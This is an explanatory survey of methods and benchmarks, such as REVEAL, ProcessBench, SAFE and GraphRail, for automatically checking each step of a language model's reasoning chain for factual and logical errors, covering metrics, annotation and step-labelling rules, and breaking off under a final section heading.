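# Automatic verifiers for reasoning chains: checking each step for specific errors compared with judging the whole chain at once

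## What a reasoning-chain verifier has to decide

A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought, is the sequence of steps a language model writes to reach an answer. A verifier is a system that reads a question and a reasoning chain and judges whether the reasoning is correct. Some verifiers are general-purpose language models told to check the reasoning, and others are models trained for the task.

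The common way to grade a language model is to compare its final answer with a reference answer. This is easy, but it ignores everything the model wrote before its final answer. The following chain is an example.

*Question: Which opened first, the Statue of Liberty or the Eiffel Tower?*

1. The Statue of Liberty opened in 1886.
2. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1879.
3. So the Statue of Liberty opened before the Eiffel Tower.
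4. The answer is the Statue of Liberty.

The final answer is right, because the tower opened in 1889. But step 2 gives a false date, and step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, because a tower that opened in 1879 would have come first. The two mistakes cancel out. Step 3 is an invalid inference, but it is easy to accept because the statement itself is true.

To catch the errors in steps 2 and 3, a verifier has to compare step 2 with a source and step 3 with the steps before it. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a test set for verifiers built around this division. Attribution means that a given source passage supports a factual claim. Logical correctness means that a step follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming the stated facts are true. A chain is sound when every factual claim in it has support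 and every inference follows. In the paper's example, a chain states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference counts as correct.

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call the first property groundedness and the second validity. They add coherence, which is whether a step's preconditions appear earlier in the chain, and utility, which is whether a step helps to reach the right answer. Without step 1 above, step 3 would lack coherence because it would compare the tower with a date the chain hadn't given. Step 3 has high utility because it leads directly to the right monument.

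### How often right answers hide faulty steps

The best evidence comes from mathematics. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built ProcessBench by having people with doctoral-level training mark the earliest wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% had a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so these percentages do not describe current systems. The rise with difficulty matters more, and it held for all the models.

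Estimates that use other measures of error need to be interpreted more carefully. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of right answers from three small models had flawed reasoning, defined as scoring below 0.8 on the paper's own quality score. The average on GSM8K is 55%, whereas the ProcessBench experts found 3.5% on the same grade-school problems. The models differ, but a gap of fifty points suggests that the score flags many chains that an expert would accept. *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning over a supplied text, reports a share of flawed chains instead of a share of right answers. Of the chains with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

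A flawed chain can also reach the right answer without its errors cancelling out. *GRACE* describes two ways this can happen. A model may use memorised knowledge instead of the supplied text, or it may make a mistake and correct it later, leaving the mistake in the chain. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines chains that jump to the right result without a connected derivation. In its experiment, models had to give a final answer with no reasoning. The right answer was often among their top candidates, especially on problems where the chains had made such jumps. The paper considers memorisation during training a significant cause, though a lucky guess is also possible when few answers are plausible, as in the question about the two monuments, which has only two.

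### The answer or the chain

A verifier may therefore predict whether the final answer is right or judge whether the chain is sound. In the running example, the answer is right but the chain is unsound, so rejecting it counts as a false alarm in a study that tests verifiers on answers and as a success in one that tests them on soundness.

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because some test whether a verifier can predict a correct final answer, while others test whether it can tell that every step is correct. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025) gives a verifier five chains for the same question, and the label records only whether the majority answer matches the reference. Jacovi and colleagues label a chain correct only if all its steps are correct. A finding that step-by-step checking helps, or fails to help, on one of these tasks does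 not show, without further argument, that the same is true of the other.

A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The reverse is rare, because if every fact is true and every inference follows, the answer should be right as well. In ProcessBench, less than 1% of cases were solutions with a wrong final answer in which the experts found no wrong step, and Zheng and colleagues discarded them. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of step-level checking on olympiad mathematics, describes a right answer as necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution.

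The ambiguity has been present since the research began. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a verifier on final-answer labels alone and acknowledged that some solutions labelled correct would contain flawed reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured final-answer errors and reasoning errors separately. They also compared outcome reward models, which learn from final answers, with process reward models, which learn from step labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements on the steps of model-written solutions, which prompted much more work on process reward models.

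Labeling each step does not remove the ambiguity, because a label can describe either the step's correctness or its value, which is the chance that a solution continuing from that step ends in the right answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish these two kinds of label in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Step 3 of the running example is incorrect but has a high value.

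A chain may be sound and still not reflect how the model reached its answer, and neither target covers this. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, reserve the word "faithfulness" for whether the chain reflects that process, and propose to test it by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. (*GRACE* uses the same word for agreement with the supplied text.) A verifier that only reads the chain can judge the argument but cannot tell whether the model relied on it.

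### What people use verifiers for

What a verifier should judge depends on how it will be used. One use is choosing among several attempts. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one their verifier ranked highest. If only the final answer matters, preferring a solution with a faulty step and a correct answer does no harm.

Verifiers also supply training signals, either by filtering the solutions a model learns from or by scoring its attempts during reinforcement learning. The choice of target affects the resulting model. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. For both, an outcome reward model selected among sampled solutions. The two models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 16.6% and 14.8%. But among solutions with correct final answers, 12.4%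 of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% of the second's. The human raters disagreed enough to make the last two figures noisy.

A verifier used to evaluate how well a model reasons, or to oversee a model whose work people cannot easily check, has to judge whether the reasoning is sound. Uesato and colleagues point out that simply comparing final answers with a reference already filters out the wrong ones, so the remaining concern is faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer. They mention teaching, where a student needs the correct steps. Zheng and colleagues are concerned with supervising systems that approach or exceed human ability, often on problems with no reference answer.

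### From one verdict to many small ones

Verifiers also differ in how finely they divide the work. The table first lists ways of prompting a general model, ordered from least to most divided, and then lists trained models.

| Design | Calls for the running example | Output if the verifier makes no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole chain | 1 | Faulty |
| One call that lists a label for every step | 1 | Step 1 correct, steps 2 and 3 wrong |
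| One call per step | 4 | The same labels, one at a time |
| One call per step and kind of error | 4 or more | Step 1 supported, step 2 contradicted by the source, step 3 does not follow |
| Trained model that scores steps | Usually 1 | A number for each step, low at steps 2 and 3 |

Jacovi and colleagues put the evidence passages, the question and the chain into one prompt and asked for a single verdict, "Correct" or "Incorrect". Pandit and colleagues had the verifier write a yes or no for every step in one response, and counted the whole solution as wrong if any step was wrong. ProcessBench is in between, with the verifier naming only the first wrong step or reporting that there is none.

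When each step gets its own call, the verifier is given the question, the earlier steps and the step it has to judge. Jacovi and colleagues divide this judgement the most. They first establish whether a step is relevant and whether it states a fact, draws an inference or does both, and only then check attribution or logic. The running example needs four questions about relevance, four about type, two about attribution and two about logic, or twelve calls if each fact comes with one passage. A per-step pipeline like this identifies what is wrong and where, but it takes more calls and needs a fixed rule to combine many small decisions into one.

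A process reward model is typically a language model with a small added component that outputs a number for each step. A threshold turns that number into a label. Recent trained verifiers combine several kinds of judgement. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model that assesses both the logic of a step and its support in retrieved passages. *BioPRM* (2026), a verifier for laboratory protocols in biology, predicts a judgement for each step, a type of error and a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

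The table leaves out step 4, which has no agreed label because it follows from step 3, and step 3 is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues leave the logical correctness of such a step undefined. Pandit and colleagues mark everything that derives from a mistake as wrong, and Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only for the earliest error. Two benchmarks could therefore give the same chain different step labels even if their annotators agreed about everything in it.

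### Measuring a verifier

Plain accuracy is misleading when most chains belong to one class. In REVEAL, only 200 of 1,002 chains are fully correct, so a program that labels every chain faulty is right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore report measures that treat the two classes separately.

Precision for a class is the share of the items a verifier assigned to that class that actually belong there. Recall is the share of the items belonging to the class that the verifier assigned to it. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either one is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct items and the accuracy on faulty items, and doesn't use precision.

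Suppose that 80 of 100 chains are faulty and 20 are sound. Verifier A rejects 72 of the faulty chains and accepts 12 of the sound ones. Its miss rate, the share of faulty chains it accepts, is 10%, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound chains it rejects, is 40%. It rejects 80 chains and accepts 20, so precision and recall are both 72/80, or 0.9, for the class "faulty" and both 12/20, or 0.6, for the class "sound".

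| Verifier | Accuracy | F1, faulty | F1, sound | Macro-F1 | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 0.84 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| Always "faulty" | 0.80 | 0.889 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Always "sound" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.451 | 0.500 |

A verifier that always answers "faulty" has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 on the faulty class, so its F1 there is 0.889, almost the same as verifier A's. Its F1 on the sound class is 0, which brings its macro-F1 to 0.444. A macro-F1 of about 0.45 therefore indicates no skill at this class balance.

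Macro-F1 also depends on the proportion of faulty to sound chains. If the proportions were reversed, with 20 faulty chains and 80 sound ones, verifier A's miss rate, false alarm rate and balanced F1 of 0.720 would stay the same, but its macro-F1 would fall to 0.626. This makes it risky to compare macro-F1 scores across datasets.

Zheng and colleagues call balanced F1 simply "F1", as do other papers that use ProcessBench, such as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). Pandit and colleagues introduced the name "balanced F1" to distinguish it from ordinary F1. On ProcessBench, a verifier gets credit for a faulty solution only if it identifies the exact step where the first error occurs, so its score can't be higher than it would be if it only had to call the solution faulty.

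## Splitting a chain into steps and checking its facts

A per-step pipeline has to split a chain into steps and make each one readable on its own before it can sort and check them. REVEAL lets researchers examine these stages one at a time, because Jacovi and colleagues collected separate human labels for relevance, type and factual support and tested language models on each.

REVEAL takes its questions from four existing datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated knowledge, such as whether a black widow would have use for peaches. MuSiQue questions require linking two facts. In Sports Understanding, the task is to judge whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and in Fermi it is to estimate quantities such as the volume of blood in a newborn baby. Three models wrote the chains: Flan-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and Flan-UL2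 with 20 billion parameters. All three are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The main split of REVEAL contains 704 questions, 1,002 chains and 3,360 steps, an average of 3.4 steps per chain.

### Making steps that can stand alone

In REVEAL, each step is a sentence. A standard program split the chains into sentences, which worked because each sentence was short and made one point. Jacovi and colleagues note that reasoning in other styles, with several facts in one sentence or facts mixed with inferences, may need an extra stage to extract the individual claims.

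Other designs use a smaller unit, the triple, made up of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Eiffel Tower, opened in, 1889). In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) have the model that answers the question write its reasoning one triple-sized step at a time, so there is nothing to split afterwards. In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) present GraphRail, which leaves the reasoning as it is and uses small trained models to extract triples from the question, the retrieved documents and the reasoning. The extraction outputs about 1,500 tokens per chain, while one of the verifiers they compare it with outputs three tokens.

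Finer splitting may not make fact checking more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets that pair a claim with a document and include the factual part of REVEAL. It broke each claim into its component facts, usually two to four, and accepted the claim only if the document supported all of them. GPT-4's average score rose from 75.3 to 75.6, while the scores of seven specialised fact checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. Splitting the claims also increased the computation needed by two to four times.

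A step also has to make sense on its own. If step 2 of the running example read "The tower opened in 1879", a search for that sentence could return passages about any tower. Jacovi and colleagues therefore used a trained model to replace pronouns and similar references with full names, a procedure called decontextualisation. They used the rewritten step as the search query, and the fact checker compared it with the passage. The rewriting sometimes failed. One step read "Brown is a basketball player" without identifying him as Jaylen Brown, and the search returned irrelevant passages.

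*MiniCheck* also found no gain in accuracy from rewriting the claims. GPT-4's rewriting changed 11% of the claims from REVEAL and between 33% and 57% of the claims from six other datasets. GPT-4's average score as a fact checker stayed the same, and the specialised checkers lost up to 1.4 points. But both experiments gave the checkers the documents. Splitting and rewriting can still help a search engine find the right document, and the paper recommends keeping the rewriting for that purpose.

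### Sorting the steps

Relevance was the least informative label. The annotators judged 98.6% of steps relevant to the question, which leaves about 47 irrelevant steps in the main split. Every model that Jacovi and colleagues tested gave the majority answer, "relevant", and so missed the irrelevant steps. This matters little in REVEAL, where an irrelevant step does not make a chain incorrect. The mistake matters only when a pipeline rejects a chain because of a false but irrelevant step. It could matter more in longer chains with more digressions.

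A step's type determines which check it gets. An attribution step brings in new information that needs a source, while a logic step draws only on the question or earlier steps. In the running example, steps 1 and 2 are attribution steps, and steps 3 and 4 are logic steps. A few steps do both, for instance by stating a new figure and calculating with it. For these, the annotators assumed the facts were true when judging the inference, and that the inference was correct when judging the facts.

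If a pipeline labels a step as the wrong type, it applies the wrong check. If it labels "So the answer is the Statue of Liberty" as a fact, it will look for a passage that supports it and probably find none. If it labels "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1879" as an inference, it won't check the date against a source.

The models did poorly at this task. PaLM-2-L, a large Google model from 2023, had a macro-F1 of 64.1, GPT-3 had 52.3, Flan-PaLM 51.2 and Flan-UL2 27.3. These scores may understate how well the models did, because only 1% of steps belong to the class "both", yet that class makes up a third of the macro-F1. A model that classified all the other steps correctly but never answered "both" would score at most about 67. PaLM-2-L could therefore be nearly perfect on the two common classes or mediocre on all three, and it is impossible to tell which from the average alone. The rare class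 cannot fully explain the low scores of the other three models.

### Finding support for a fact

For each attribution step, Jacovi and colleagues retrieved three paragraphs from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. Two came from a search by meaning and one from a search by shared words. Annotators then read the paragraphs in turn and chose one of four labels for each:

- Fully supported: the paragraph confirms everything in the step.
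- Partially supported: the paragraph confirms the important information but leaves out a detail.
- Contradictory: the paragraph conflicts with something in the step.
- Unsupported: some important information is missing from the paragraph, but nothing conflicts.

They stopped at the first paragraph that fully supported or contradicted the step, or after the third if none did. When support existed, it was usually in the first paragraph.

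This procedure found that 43.8% of the attribution steps were fully supported, 38.6% were unsupported, and the rest were partially supported or contradicted. Of the chains, 77.3% had at least one step without full support, while only 18.5% had at least one logical error.

Jeon and colleagues later found something similar in Search-R1, a model trained in 2025 to use a search engine as it reasons. They examined 500 of its chains on each of three datasets and classified between 28% and 55% as failing because the model took a claim from an irrelevant document or made one with no evidence. The model had the right document but reasoned badly from it in only 7% to 9% of chains.

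An unsupported step can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues sampled 40 unsupported steps, ten from each source dataset, and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. One of the true steps was "Cricketers do not kick field goals", which few encyclopedias would state.

| What the check of 40 unsupported steps found | Steps |
|---|---|
| The step was false | 19 |
| True; the passage was relevant, but confirming the step took further reasoning or general knowledge | 13 |
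| True; the passage was irrelevant | 6 |
| True; the passage supported only one of the step's two claims | 1 |
| True; the rewriting left a name unclear and the passage was irrelevant | 1 |

The paper concludes that imperfect retrieval accounts for about half of the unsupported cases. Its breakdown suggests a more specific explanation. In 13 of the 21 true cases, the search had found a relevant passage, and many readers would supply the missing part themselves. For example, one passage said that the computer scientist Deborah Estrin belonged to the ACM, and the annotator did not connect this with the Association for Computing Machinery. A better search engine would help with some of these steps, and so would a less literal standard of support.

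If the sample is typical, about a fifth of all attribution steps in REVEAL are true statements labeled "unsupported". The 77.3% figure therefore measures how often a chain went beyond the retrieved passages, and it overstates how often the models said something false. Any verifier that follows REVEAL's definition will likewise reject a chain over a true fact that its sources omit. This can be right in medicine or law, where a claim may need a citation, but it is mostly unhelpful for a question about cricket.

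### How far the annotators agreed

Jacovi and colleagues split the labelling into two tasks because they found that thinking about logic and thinking about sources interfered with each other. In one task, annotators read the whole chain and labelled relevance, type and logic. In the other, they compared single steps with passages. Thirteen annotators did the work after three pilot rounds. Each item received labels from five of them, with a written reason for each label. Jacovi and colleagues filled gaps in about 5% of the labels themselves, with three judgements for each. Annotating one step took five to ten minutes.

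Even so, agreement was moderate. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so the annotators disagreed about half as often as they would have by labelling at random with the same frequencies.

If fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label for a step's factual support or logic, Jacovi and colleagues moved the whole chain to a separate collection, REVEAL-Open. This removed 224 chains, or 18% of the total. They found that about a quarter of the factual disputes were over general knowledge, such as whether an animal described as having prey can be called a predator. Nearly another quarter were over the boundaries between labels, especially between "partially supported" and "unsupported". Others concerned time, as when a step calls Maradona a soccer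 player and the passage calls him a former player.

Some of this disagreement disappears when annotators only have to decide whether a passage fully supports a step, because "partially supported" and "unsupported" then count as the same answer, but the disputes over general knowledge remain. All the published verifier scores on REVEAL come from the main split, so they measure performance on chains that people found comparatively easy to judge. Scores would probably be lower on a random sample of chains, and the right answers for the disputed 18% are not obvious.

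### Automatic fact checkers

The simplest automatic test gives a fact checker one rewritten step and one passage, and the checker classifies whether the passage fully supports the step. Partial support, contradiction and lack of support all count as "no". About 76% of the pairs are labeled "no", so always predicting "no" would give a macro-F1 of about 43.

An entailment classifier, a model trained to predict whether one text implies another, did best, with a macro-F1 of 88.4. It was based on Google's T5 model, had 11 billion parameters and was trained on five public collections of labelled sentence pairs. PaLM-2-L scored 85.9, Flan-PaLM 85.1, GPT-3 81.4 and Flan-UL2 65.2. FacTool, a fact-checking pipeline built on GPT-3, scored 71.1. For this narrow task, specialised training made up for a fiftyfold difference in size between the classifier and Flan-PaLM. The classifier did not have the same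 advantage in recognising contradictions as a separate class or in judging inferences.

Researchers have since tested many more fact checkers on REVEAL through LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark whose test set includes 1,710 REVEAL claims. It uses balanced accuracy, which resembles balanced F1 but is the plain average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of general and specialised models as of October 2025, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the leading scores as of November 2026.

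| Fact checker | REVEAL | Average over the benchmark | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment classifier | 87.2 | 61.0 | *MiniCheck* |
| GPT-4 | 87.8 | 75.3 | *MiniCheck* |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 88.8 | 72.7 | *MiniCheck* |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 75.9 | Bergeron and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.5 | 73.8 | Bergeron and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 77.6 | Bergeron and colleagues |
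| d1-ultra | 91.6 | 78.5 | Hobbs and Hinson |
| GauntletScore | 90.6 | 79.5 | Hobbs and Hinson |

The averages in the first three rows cover ten datasets, and those in the other rows cover eleven. From its description, the T5 classifier in the first row appears to be the one that performed best in the original REVEAL experiments.

Scores on REVEAL have hardly changed, while average scores across the benchmark have risen a lot. The T5 classifier has the lowest average of the systems in *MiniCheck*, 61.0, but its REVEAL score is within five points of the best in 2026. Bergeron and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B specifically for fact checking and raised its average from 73.8 to 75.7, but its REVEAL score went from 89.5 to 89.3. This is probably because REVEAL's claims are unusually easy to check. They are short, mostly make sense on their own, and come with passages of about 100 words. On the benchmark's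 news summaries, which pair several sentences with a full article, the six systems with the highest published averages score between 64 and 68.

GauntletScore asks separate models a closed question about each part of a claim, combines the answers by a fixed rule, and accepts a contradiction only if two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson, who are founders of the company that sells it, report a score of 90.6 on REVEAL. One of its component models scored 90.8 when given the whole claim in a single question. The full pipeline therefore did not help on reasoning steps, although it did on the news summaries.

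The remaining errors are mostly unsupported claims that were accepted. On REVEAL, GauntletScore accepted 14.7% of the unsupported claims and rejected 4.0% of the supported ones. Its two main component models accepted 16% and 19% of the unsupported claims and rejected 5% or less of the supported ones. Balanced accuracy partly hides this problem. Unsupported claims outnumber supported ones by more than three to one, so GauntletScore wrongly accepted 193 claims and wrongly rejected only 16. These counts give a macro-F1, the measure Jacovi and colleagues used, of about 85, which is lower than the T5 classifier's 88.4. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different selections of REVEAL's claims, but it gives no sign of large progress.

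*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) shows that two verifiers with similar balanced accuracy can differ in how many unsupported claims they accept. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a cheap commercial model that outputs a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracies were 73.8 and 73.3, too close to tell apart, but GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23.2%. This miss rate is more useful than balanced accuracy for judging a verifier meant to find faulty steps. Only 45 of the claims came from REVEAL, so the gap on reasoning steps could be different.

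It is hard to say how much higher scores on REVEAL could go. The labels have been public since 2024, so some models may have seen them in training. Human disagreement may also limit scores, since three votes out of five are enough to decide a label. A fact checker that disagrees with a label decided three to two may be agreeing with the two outvoted annotators.

### What counts as an error

REVEAL uses a short list of error types. A fact can lack full support in three ways, and an inference is either correct or incorrect. Verifiers built to guide a model while it is still reasoning tend to have longer lists, because their feedback has to identify what to fix. *SAFE*, for example, has ten types of error in four groups.

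| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Procedural | Carrying on after reaching the answer; a step that adds nothing; a step off the topic; repeating an earlier step |
| Attribution | A claim absent from the passages; linking two things while skipping a necessary link between them; overlooking evidence that is present; contradicting the passages |
| Logical | Inferring a relation that the earlier steps do not establish |
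| Final answer | A conclusion that the reasoning does not reach |

Kwon and colleagues trained the verifier in *SAFE*, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 11,500 examples. It checks the groups in the order shown and gives a faulty step exactly one type, along with a diagnosis and advice on correcting it. A step that is both repetitive and false would therefore count as repetitive. REVEAL labels factual support and logic separately, so one step can fail on both.

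*SAFE* differs most from REVEAL in its procedural group of errors. Repeating a true statement or going off topic doesn't make an argument unsound, and REVEAL allows both. *SAFE* treats them as errors because they waste steps and can lead the model away from the question, so it would fail a chain for a harmless digression that REVEAL would accept.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether each group of errors was useful by leaving it out of the verifier's training. Across the three models that wrote the reasoning, average answer accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.6 points without attribution errors, 1.0 to 2.5 without procedural errors and 0.7 to 1.3 without logical errors. These results fit the pattern in REVEAL, where facts cause more trouble than logic. However, they measure how often the final answer was right after correction, not how accurately the verifier recognised each type of error.

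GraphRail starts from the question rather than a list of faults. It turns the question into a set of requirements, then checks whether the documents contain what is required, whether the reasoning addresses it, and whether the two agree. For the two monuments, the requirements would be (Statue of Liberty, opened in, ?) and (Eiffel Tower, opened in, ?). A document gives 1889 for the Eiffel Tower and the reasoning gives 1879, so GraphRail reports a conflict. If no document gave the date, the result would be "unsupported". If a document gave it but the reasoning never mentioned it, the result would be "unused". The other possible results are "grounded", "open" (the reasoning addresses the requirement without giving a value) and "missing" (neither the documents nor the reasoning cover it).

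A fixed procedure makes these comparisons without relying on a language model's judgment. It measures how similar two triples are in each known field and uses the lowest similarity as the score, so a close match in one field can't make up for a mismatch in another. Two triples match if the score is at least 0.60. A chain counts as faulty if any claim is unsupported or in conflict, or if a requirement is missing at the end. None of the three comparisons checks a step against earlier steps, so an invalid inference such as step 3 has no label of its own.

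Jeon and colleagues emphasise that GraphRail finds more of the faulty chains than model-based verifiers do. On Search-R1's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, GraphRail found 96.0% of the faulty chains with a precision of 58.1%, while GPT-4.1 mini found 56.2% with a precision of 82.8%. But the paper's own analysis found some failure in 54.8% of Search-R1's HotpotQA chains, so a program that rejected every chain would find all the faulty ones with a precision of 54.8%, only 3.3 points below GraphRail's.

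If the same share applies to the verification test, GraphRail rejected about 84% of the correct chains and GPT-4.1 mini rejected about 14%. Their balanced F1 scores would then be roughly 0.28 and 0.68, which reverses the paper's ranking. Under the same assumption, GraphRail's ordinary F1 on the other two datasets, where errors are even more common, would be slightly lower than the score from rejecting every chain. GraphRail would therefore save little work for a person reviewing the chains it flags. Its separate results, such as "missing" and "unused", may still be useful for telling a model whether to search again or reread what it has. With this feedback, Search-R1 answered more questions correctly on all three datasets, with the largest gain on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 38.8% to 46.4%. A model that used a more rigid search format improved on only one of the three.

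### Steps that follow an error

Steps that come after an error in a chain are hard to label because they may follow validly from a wrong premise. REVEAL leaves the logical correctness of later steps undefined if the error was an invalid inference, but still labels it if the error was a false fact. Factual claims are labeled in either case, since those labels depend only on the passages.

By contrast, Hard2Verify counts every later step that depends on the mistake as wrong, and ProcessBench ignores whatever comes after the first error.

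The rule for labeling steps after an error can greatly change a verifier's score. Suppose a ten-step derivation makes an invalid inference at step 4, and each later step follows from the one before. A verifier rejects step 4 and accepts the other nine. It gets a perfect score under the ProcessBench rule. It also gets a perfect score under REVEAL's rule, because steps 5 to 10 have no logical label and are not counted. Under the Hard2Verify rule, steps 4 to 10 are all wrong, so the verifier has missed six of the seven wrong steps.

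Each rule suits a different purpose. Finding the first error is enough to decide whether the whole chain is sound. The Hard2Verify rule identifies which later steps depend on the error, which is necessary for collecting correct statements from a partly wrong solution. REVEAL's rule spares annotators a judgement they find difficult. In REVEAL-Open, an invalid inference in an earlier step was a factor in 29% of the disputed logic steps, even though the instructions left such cases undefined.

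*SAFE* largely avoids the problem by checking each step before the model writes the next one. In the running example, the verifier would report that step 2 contradicts the source, the model would replace 1879 with 1889, and step 3 would then follow. The model gets up to three attempts to repair a step. This works only when the verifier can intervene during the reasoning. GraphRail can also intervene, but when it examines a finished chain, it compares each claim with the documents retrieved before that step, regardless of earlier errors. A claim the model made too soon remains unsupported even if a later search confirms it.

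## Checking whether a step follows, and why contradictions are missed

The verifiers tested on REVEAL were poor at recognising when a passage contradicts a claim and when a step does not follow from the steps before it. Detecting a contradiction requires comparing a sentence with a source, while checking whether a step follows requires only the question and the earlier part of the chain, so a verifier could be good at one and bad at the other.

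### Four ways a step can fail

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting a source | "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1879", when the passage gives 1889 | The step and the passage cannot both be true |
| Contradicting earlier steps | "The statue opened in 1886. The tower opened in 1879. So the statue opened first." | The steps cannot all be true |
| Invalid inference without contradiction | "The tower is taller than the statue, so it opened later." | The reason given does not support the conclusion, though both may be true |
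| Missing justification | "The statue opened in 1886, so it opened before the tower." | The step would follow if the chain also gave the tower's date |

When a step is an invalid inference or is missing justification, the earlier steps neither imply it nor rule it out. The step is missing justification if a reader can complete the argument with a true premise. Otherwise, it is an invalid inference. The tower's opening date completes the argument about the year 1886, but the argument about height needs the false premise that taller monuments open later.

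REVEAL uses one label, "incorrect", for all logical errors. In one of its example chains, the steps are that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, and the conclusion is that a black widow would have use for peaches. The conclusion doesn't follow from these steps, though nothing in them contradicts it. Jacovi and colleagues define a correct logic step as one that a reader can infer from the previous steps, yet they asked annotators whether the inference was "consistent with the previous steps". An annotator who took that wording literally would accept the conclusion about peaches. But the answer options included "correct inference" and "incorrect inference", so most annotators probably applied the stricter test.

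Some verifiers give contradiction a separate label, as the trained verifier PathFinder-PRM does for consistency. These verifiers need a rule for chains in which the model corrects itself. *AbductionBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning towards explanations, has a model judge mark a step only if a later step contradicts it and the chain never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. A chain that gives 1879 and then corrects it to 1889 is therefore not marked. The judge marks the earlier of the two conflicting steps, whereas REVEAL would mark the later one.

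### The results by class

In REVEAL's three-way fact task, a verifier decides whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does not contain enough information. Only about 210 of the 3,502 claim-passage pairs (6%) are contradictions. PaLM-2-L had the best macro-F1 (70.7), followed by Flan-PaLM (66.0), the T5 entailment classifier (55.0), GPT-3 (51.3) and Flan-UL2 (50.4).

The paper doesn't report a separate score for contradictions, but we can estimate it roughly. PaLM-2-L had an F1 of 80.0 on supported pairs in the two-way version of the task. If it kept that score and reached about 90 on "not enough information", its F1 on contradictions would be only about 42.

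The T5 classifier's drop from 88.4 in the two-way task to 55.0 is weak evidence of how well it detects contradictions. It outputs one number for how strongly the passage supports the claim, so a low number can mean either that the passage contradicts the claim or that it doesn't address it. Its two-way results imply that it would score about 58 if it handled supported pairs as before and labelled everything else "not enough information". The lack of a contradiction label could therefore explain most of the drop by itself.

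The logic task has only two labels, and the paper's appendix gives the F1 for each. The last two columns below are estimated from those scores, assuming that 20% of the steps are incorrect, as the paper's results table states.

| Verifier | F1, correct steps | F1, incorrect steps | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 90.3 | 64.9 | 30% | 12% |
| Flan-PaLM | 90.2 | 47.1 | 63% | 5% |
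| Flan-UL2 | 85.1 | 33.8 | 69% | 13% |
| GPT-3 | 86.7 | 32.2 | 74% | 9% |
| T5 classifier | 57.6 | 37.1 | 25% | 57% |
| Always "correct" | 88.9 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Always "incorrect" | 0 | 33.3 | 0% | 100% |

The paper's counts of steps suggest that the share of incorrect steps may be closer to 15%. That would lower all the miss rates, especially PaLM-2-L's, but GPT-3, Flan-UL2 and Flan-PaLM would still miss at least half of the incorrect steps.

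A program that accepts every step would score 88.9 on correct steps, so the high scores there are not evidence of skill. GPT-3 and Flan-UL2 scored lower than that on correct steps, and on incorrect steps they did about as well as a program that rejects every step. The paper's main text gives the F1 on incorrect steps as about 33 to 47, which leaves out PaLM-2-L's much higher 64.9.

### Why verifiers accept faulty steps

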